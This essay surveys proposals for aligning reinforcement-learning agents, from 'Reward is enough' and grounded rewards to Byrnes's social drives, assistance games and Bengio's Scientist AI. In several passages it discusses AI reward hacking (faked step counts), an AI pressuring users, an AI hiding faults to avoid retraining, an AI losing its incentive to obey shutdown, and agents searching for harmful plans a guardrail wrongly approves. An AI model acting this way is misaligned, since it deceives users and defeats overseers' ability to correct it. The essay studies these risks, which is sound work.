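In their 2021 paper "Reward is enough", David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. A squirrel whose only reward is food still has to recognise nuts, control its paws, remember where it buried its stores and keep rivals away from them, so none of these abilities needs a separate reward. They argued that a powerful learner with one simple goal in a rich enough environment would need so many skills that it would become generally intelligent.

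This is a claim about what reward in general can achieve, and it doesn't depend on human feedback. Go is the best evidence for it. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes AlphaGo's reward as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero at every other moment.

In other games, developers have added rewards to guide learning. When OpenAI trained agents to play Dota 2, a complex team game, it gave them partial rewards for behaviour that experts thought would lead to a win. An agent rewarded only for the result learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress stalled for a while midway through training. Sony's developers rewarded a racing program for its progress around the track, but found that it would follow a fast opponent rather than risk a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking. Mathewson concludes that rewards have always come from people, even when a program computes them.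 Silver and his co-authors did not guarantee how quickly an agent would learn, so slow learning doesn't refute their claim, but a method that needs more attempts than anyone could run is not a realistic route to AGI.

David Abel and colleagues raised a more formal objection in "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward", also from 2021. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's current situation and action, and they proved that no such reward can express certain simple tasks. Suppose a delivery robot goes down two corridors in turn. Its owners don't mind whether it keeps left or right, as long as it does the same in both. Keeping left throughout must then earn as much as keeping right throughout:

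r₁(L) + r₂(L) = r₁(R) + r₂(R)

The two inconsistent routes earn r₁(L) + r₂(R) and r₁(R) + r₂(L). Their total equals that of the two consistent routes, so no reward of this form can make both consistent routes earn more than both inconsistent ones. The problem disappears if the robot remembers which side it used last and the reward can depend on that memory. The theorem therefore shows why the agent's situation should be described fully, but it does not refute the main hypothesis.

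The hypothesis has little bearing on alignment. A squirrel's skill at hiding nuts does nothing for the other squirrels.

### Rewards from measurable effects

Silver and Sutton addressed human wishes more directly in a 2025 paper, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They expect agents to reach superhuman ability mainly by learning from their own experience, with rewards from "grounded" signals, which are quantities an agent can measure in the world. Their examples include profit, exam results, energy use and heart rate. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain algorithms, reproduces their proposal at length in his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

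A single signal such as profit wouldn't give people an assistant they could direct, so they suggest letting the user shape the reward:

1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network chooses signals that fit the goal, perhaps heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and combines them into one number.
3. The agent learns to raise that number.
4. The user reports now and then how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the combination.

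Suppose the reward starts at 1 point per thousand steps and 1 point per hour of sleep. The agent gets the user up early to walk, which raises the daily count from 8,000 steps to 14,000 and cuts sleep from 8 hours to 6, so the reward rises by 4 points. The user complains of exhaustion, and the network raises the value of an hour's sleep to 4 points. The same change would now lower the reward by 2 points, so the agent lets the user sleep. A single complaint has corrected behaviour that the agent may have learned over weeks. This is what Silver and Sutton mean when they say that a small amount of human data could support a great deal of autonomous learning.

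Measurements replace most of the ratings, and the system learns from the remaining feedback which measurements matter. This could help with the career request, because an agent could follow up six months later and find out whether its advice worked. Verifiable rewards also come from outcomes, but someone has to write the check in advance.

Silver and Sutton's main evidence is about what agents can do. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Its success depended on a checker that it could not fool. They only sketch the part of their plan meant to keep an agent aligned, a reward that adapts to its user. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that an agent told to make paperclips would change course once it noticed it was distressing people, but he adds that making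 this safe will take an enormous amount of research.

### Sutton and Javed's case for continual learning

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, the company of the games programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), he calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas. The lab is named after his OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge". According to *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* (钟, 2026), an option is an action that extends over time, and the agent learns a model of its world that predicts where its options will lead.

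In an October interview published by Sequoia Capital as *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that the phrase "continual learning" would once have made no sense, because all learning was continual. But a language model learns in training and then stops. Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant updating. For the same reason, they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

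If Sutton and Javed are right, the training environments that AI companies now build will never cover enough of the world. Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar conclusion by considering tasks that nobody can repeat thousands of times. But Sutton and Javed's hypothesis doesn't show how often an agent must update its knowledge. A model that can take notes, look things up and receive new training every few months might be good enough for most jobs.

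The best evidence for their approach predates Oak Lab. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* on networks that had to learn one task after another. In one series, each task was to tell two kinds of image apart. The accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, kept the networks able to learn by resetting a few little-used units at a time during training.

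Those experiments concern a network's ability to learn new things. Catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it has already learned, is a separate problem. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but the image experiments do not establish this. Oak Lab's aim of a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, is much further away.

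Continual learning also makes alignment harder to check. Developers can test a fixed model before they release it and assume it will behave much the same afterwards. An agent that never stops learning may act on goals it didn't have during testing. Sutton and Javed's argument for continual learning also doesn't settle which rewards such an agent should learn from.

### Byrnes's case for a field of reward design

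Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful AI will be reinforcement learning agents, but he strongly disagrees that the two know how to direct one. He expects an agent with the rewards they propose to be callously indifferent to whether people live or die, and to cooperate only while doing so benefits it.

Byrnes's simplest objection is that the agent can raise a measurement without doing what the user wanted. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the agent could attach it to a paint shaker. In the fitness example, 20,000 false steps a day would add 20 points, whether an hour of sleep is worth 1 point or 4. Adjusting the weights doesn't help unless steps are ignored altogether. A satisfaction report can fail in the same way if the agent can pressure the user who gives it. Byrnes compares the set of possible rewards to a "100-dimensional snake pit", where choosing cleverly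 doesn't help because every option is bad.

Developers deal with such tricks today by watching what an agent does, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work until agents plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. An agent that expects its developers to retrain it would then do best by hiding the fault. His prediction is hard to test because he also expects retraining to work on weaker agents. In a comment below the essay, he called the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 a minor problem that companies would soon fix without new ideas. The low cheating rates of some models in Gray Swan's tests partly support this.

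Many people find Byrnes's picture of a callous agent implausible because today's chatbots seem kind. He thinks their impression of chatbots is partly justified. A language model learns to produce what people write, so it picks up human ways of behaving along with human knowledge. An agent that learns from reward doesn't pick up human behavior this way. If it sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but it will join the queue only if it already wants some. It can also learn a great deal about people's feelings, as facts it can use to get what it wants.

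Current systems combine the two kinds of training. Byrnes argued in July 2026 that imitation still accounts for most of what language models can do. If so, his warning applies mainly to future systems. But SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training now uses more computing power than pretraining, and nobody knows how much reinforcement learning it takes to wear away the habits a model learned from human text.

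#### Rewards that depend on more than behaviour

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes traces the problem to what he calls "behaviourist" rewards, which depend only on what an agent visibly does and how the world changes. Under such rewards, a penalty for stealing is effectively a penalty for getting caught. Each small theft that goes undetected teaches the agent that it benefits from stealing unnoticed, and it applies this lesson to larger thefts. Baum reached a similar result when analysing monitors that miss some violations.

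Byrnes thinks humans are proof that other kinds of reward exist. Most people would refuse to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens for a cup of tea, even if nobody could find out. Their brains evidently produce some reward or penalty without any outside event to trigger it. He suggests that part of the brain's reward system takes the rest of the brain's activity as input, so that just thinking about a friend in pain feels bad. In a machine, the equivalent would be a reward that depends partly on the agent's internal state.

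He therefore wants reward design to become its own research field, with human social instincts as its main example. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* supports the same programme and describes his division of the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem starts out knowing little and can learn almost anything, while the mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the goals and rewards that shape the learning.

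*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which Byrnes published in July 2026, is his most detailed attempt to apply this to AGI. He concentrates on two drives:

| Drive | What triggers the reward | What it might produce in an AGI | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | Believing that a friend feels pleasure | A wish for people to be happy | It drugs everyone into permanent bliss |
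| Approval | Believing that a friend thinks well of you | Pride in being honest and helpful, and respect for what people want | It manipulates people into admiring it |

He would leave out two matching human drives, to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to provoke it. The drives he keeps are supposed to restrain each other. For example, an agent that took pride in respecting people's wishes would not put them on a heroin drip, even if the drip would make them happy.

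Byrnes is far from sure that this would work. An agent might sympathize with teddy bears, or fail to sympathize with people. He also worries that human honesty depends on a slight fear of exposure. When tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and ashamed, but a superintelligence could plan lies that nobody would ever detect. He counters that people also act well to live up to the imagined opinion of a cartoon character or of Jesus, whom they can't hope to manipulate. Neither argument is conclusive, because both rely on how people behave among others of roughly equal power.

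In this design, a built-in drive would replace the rating, and the agent would still learn what particular people want because it would care about them. Nobody has built such an agent. Byrnes's account of the brain's reward circuit is a hypothesis, and he wrote in 2025 that neither he nor anyone else had a good plan. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), a review dated December 4, 2026, describes the same main threat as in 2019. He thinks human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which is different from language models and more powerful. He wrote in the 2025 edition that he expects someone eventually to reverse-engineer or reinvent it, and his case for urgency depends on that forecast. If language models reach AGI first, the habits they take from human text may matter more than the drives he wants to design.

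#### Whether one number can be stable

Some critics accept that rewards matter but doubt that any single number, however well designed, could safely guide a powerful agent. Optimising one quantity strongly tends to produce extreme results, so they would add constraints, several separate objectives and checks on the agent's reasoning. Peter Vamplew and colleagues made a related argument in "Scalar reward is not enough", their 2022 reply to Silver's group.

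Suppose an agent plans how a user will spend 10 free hours a week, with a reward of 0.6 for each hour of Spanish and 0.4 for each hour of exercise. The best plan is 10 hours of Spanish and no exercise at all. If the reward is instead

0.6 · √(hours of Spanish) + 0.4 · √(hours of exercise)

then each extra hour of the same activity is worth less than the one before, and the best plan is 6.9 hours of Spanish and 3.1 of exercise. Both rewards are single numbers. The extreme plan in the first case comes from the shape of the formula, which a designer can change.

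Hunger resembles the second formula, because food is worth less to an animal that has just eaten. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) proposes brains as a model for AI safety because a small set of wants keeps durable control over a much larger cognitive system. That control is looser than the article suggests. People satisfy sugar cravings with sweeteners and use contraception to have sex without reproducing, which makes them skilled reward hackers by the standard of whatever evolution "rewarded". A curved formula does not prevent this kind of failure, since false steps from a paint shaker would still raise the score. The critics' argument is therefore strongest where the number depends on something the agent can tamper with.

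People also sometimes override their rewards. Byrnes's example is someone who avoids a highly rewarding drug because they don't want to become an addict. A designer would consider this goal misgeneralisation.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

Assistance games take a different approach to the problem of writing down a reward, which is to leave the machine uncertain about it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell set out the idea in 2016, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine play a game in which both receive the same reward,

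r(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the person's and the machine's actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises it by Bayes' rule whenever the person does something:

P(θ | a_H) ∝ P(a_H | θ) · P(θ)

A request, a correction or a frown is evidence about θ. The machine, unlike a policy trained against a finished reward model, keeps learning about the person while it helps and can choose actions in order to learn more.

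#### A choice between acting and asking

A railway company asks an assistant for the cheapest way to strengthen its bridge. The cheapest way would close the line for a year and cut off a village, while working at night would cost more but keep the trains running. The assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the company cares only about cost and a 20% chance that it would want to keep the village's rail link if it thought about it. Asking the company takes time worth 1 point.

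| Choice | Value if only cost matters (80%) | Value if the village matters too (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the line | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Work at night | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then choose the better plan | 9 | 3 | 7.8 |

The assistant asks even though no rule requires it to. Asking is the best choice as long as the assistant puts the chance that only cost matters between 17% and 96%. Above that range, the assistant closes the line, and below it, the assistant arranges night work. If the company's answers are right only 80% of the time, and the assistant knows this, the value of asking falls to about 5.9, which is still higher than the value of acting immediately.

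Supporters see this as a basis for safe behaviour in general. An assistant that might be wrong has a reason to let people correct it or switch it off, because their decision carries information about θ. It also gains nothing from flattering them or giving a false impression of success, because its reward depends on what they want.

The assistant has no reason to defer once it is no longer uncertain about θ. If it is 99% sure that it should close the line, it will do so without asking, and the village will lose its trains if it is wrong. The designers might also have left the village out of the possible values of θ, and then no answer could lead the assistant to take it into account. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that such errors in the range of possible rewards can remove a machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

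The formula for revising beliefs also requires P(a_H | θ), a model of how people with given wishes behave. If the manager approves the closure because nobody has mentioned the village, an assistant that treats managers as fully informed will draw the wrong conclusion about what the manager wants. RLHF has the same weakness when raters miss a mistake, except that the error is then in the reward model, while in assistance games it is in the model of the person.

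#### AssistanceZero

Until recently researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings, because planning under uncertainty about another person's goal takes so much computation. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, worked on a much larger one in "AssistanceZero" (2025). Their assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to list and assign each a probability.

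AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo, which plans by searching through possible moves using a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues added predictions, based on everything the player has done so far, of what the player will do next and how much reward an action will earn. The search can then compare placing a block the player probably wants with placing one that might have to be removed. When the player removes a block, the assistant gets new evidence about the player's plan.

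The assistant did better than those trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning. In a study with real players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. It is the most substantial working system among this section's designs that try to learn people's wishes without ratings, and it shows that assistance games can work beyond toy problems.

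Still, what a player wants to build in Minecraft is relatively easy to infer. Each block is either part of the planned house or not, the player knows what they want, and the researchers could train the assistant with simulated players whose goals they had chosen. To train an assistant to give career advice, they would need a realistic model of what people might want from their working lives and how those wishes affect what they type. A language model could perhaps provide this, but the assistant would then inherit the language model's mistakes about people.

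### Bengio's Scientist AI

All the designs so far produce a system that acts to pursue goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks this is the dangerous part. In "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals to pursue in the world.

It would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. For an answer y to a question x, given data D, the probability is

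P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, T) · P(T | D)

where the sum runs over the theories T. Each theory counts in proportion to how well the data support it, so the system doesn't bet everything on the likeliest one.

Suppose someone asks whether the old bridge would fail under heavier trains. The system gives a 90% probability to the theory that the steel is modern and 10% to the theory that it is old. The chance of failure is 0.1% if the steel is modern and 50% if it is old, so the system's answer is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%. A system that used only the most likely theory would put the risk at 0.1%.

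This design replaces the human rating with accuracy. A Scientist AI would treat people's statements and preferences as data to explain. It would take the raters' preference for the confident bridge report as evidence about the raters, not about the strength of the steel.

The system would learn about human wishes in the same way, as facts about people, and nothing in its training would make it act on them. People would still have to decide what to do with its answers. Bengio and his colleagues suggest using it to speed up scientific research and as a guardrail for other AI systems. As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate was above a limit. A limit of 1% would stop the heavier trains. Somebody has to define harm and set the limit, so the design reduces the problem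 of specifying what people want but does not remove it.

The 2025 paper describes a research plan, not a finished system. A related 2024 paper, "Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?", derives limits on the probability of harm under stated assumptions and tests guardrails based on those limits in a very simple simulated environment. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. When LawZero announced its board in January 2026, he told *Fortune* that over the past year he had become considerably more optimistic about solving the problem. His optimism is a reason to watch the project, but it is weaker evidence than a trained system that others could test.

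#### Whether useful systems need goals

The main objection to Scientist AI is that an adviser limited to answering questions is less useful than an agent that can run a company or repair software overnight, and firms that build agents will tend to earn more. Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that long-term goals are probably necessary for real AGI, though he regrets it.

It would also be easy to turn the adviser into an agent with a short program that repeatedly asks which action is most likely to achieve some goal and carries out the answer. The program would contain the goal, and the Scientist AI would supply the intelligence. Even science involves acting, since researchers have to choose experiments, and a system that chooses them well is pursuing information. Bengio and his colleagues hope to keep such choices narrow and open to inspection.

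Companies want agents, and the guardrail would let them keep using agents while checking what the agents do. It becomes less reliable the harder an agent searches for a harmful plan that it will approve. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, an agent that proposes a thousand independent harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. A policy can exploit errors in its reward model in the same way. Averaging over theories reduces the risk only if some of the theories recognise the harm. Developers could stop an agent after a few rejected proposals, which would limit the search but also interrupt legitimate work whenever the guardrail wrongly rejected harmless plans.
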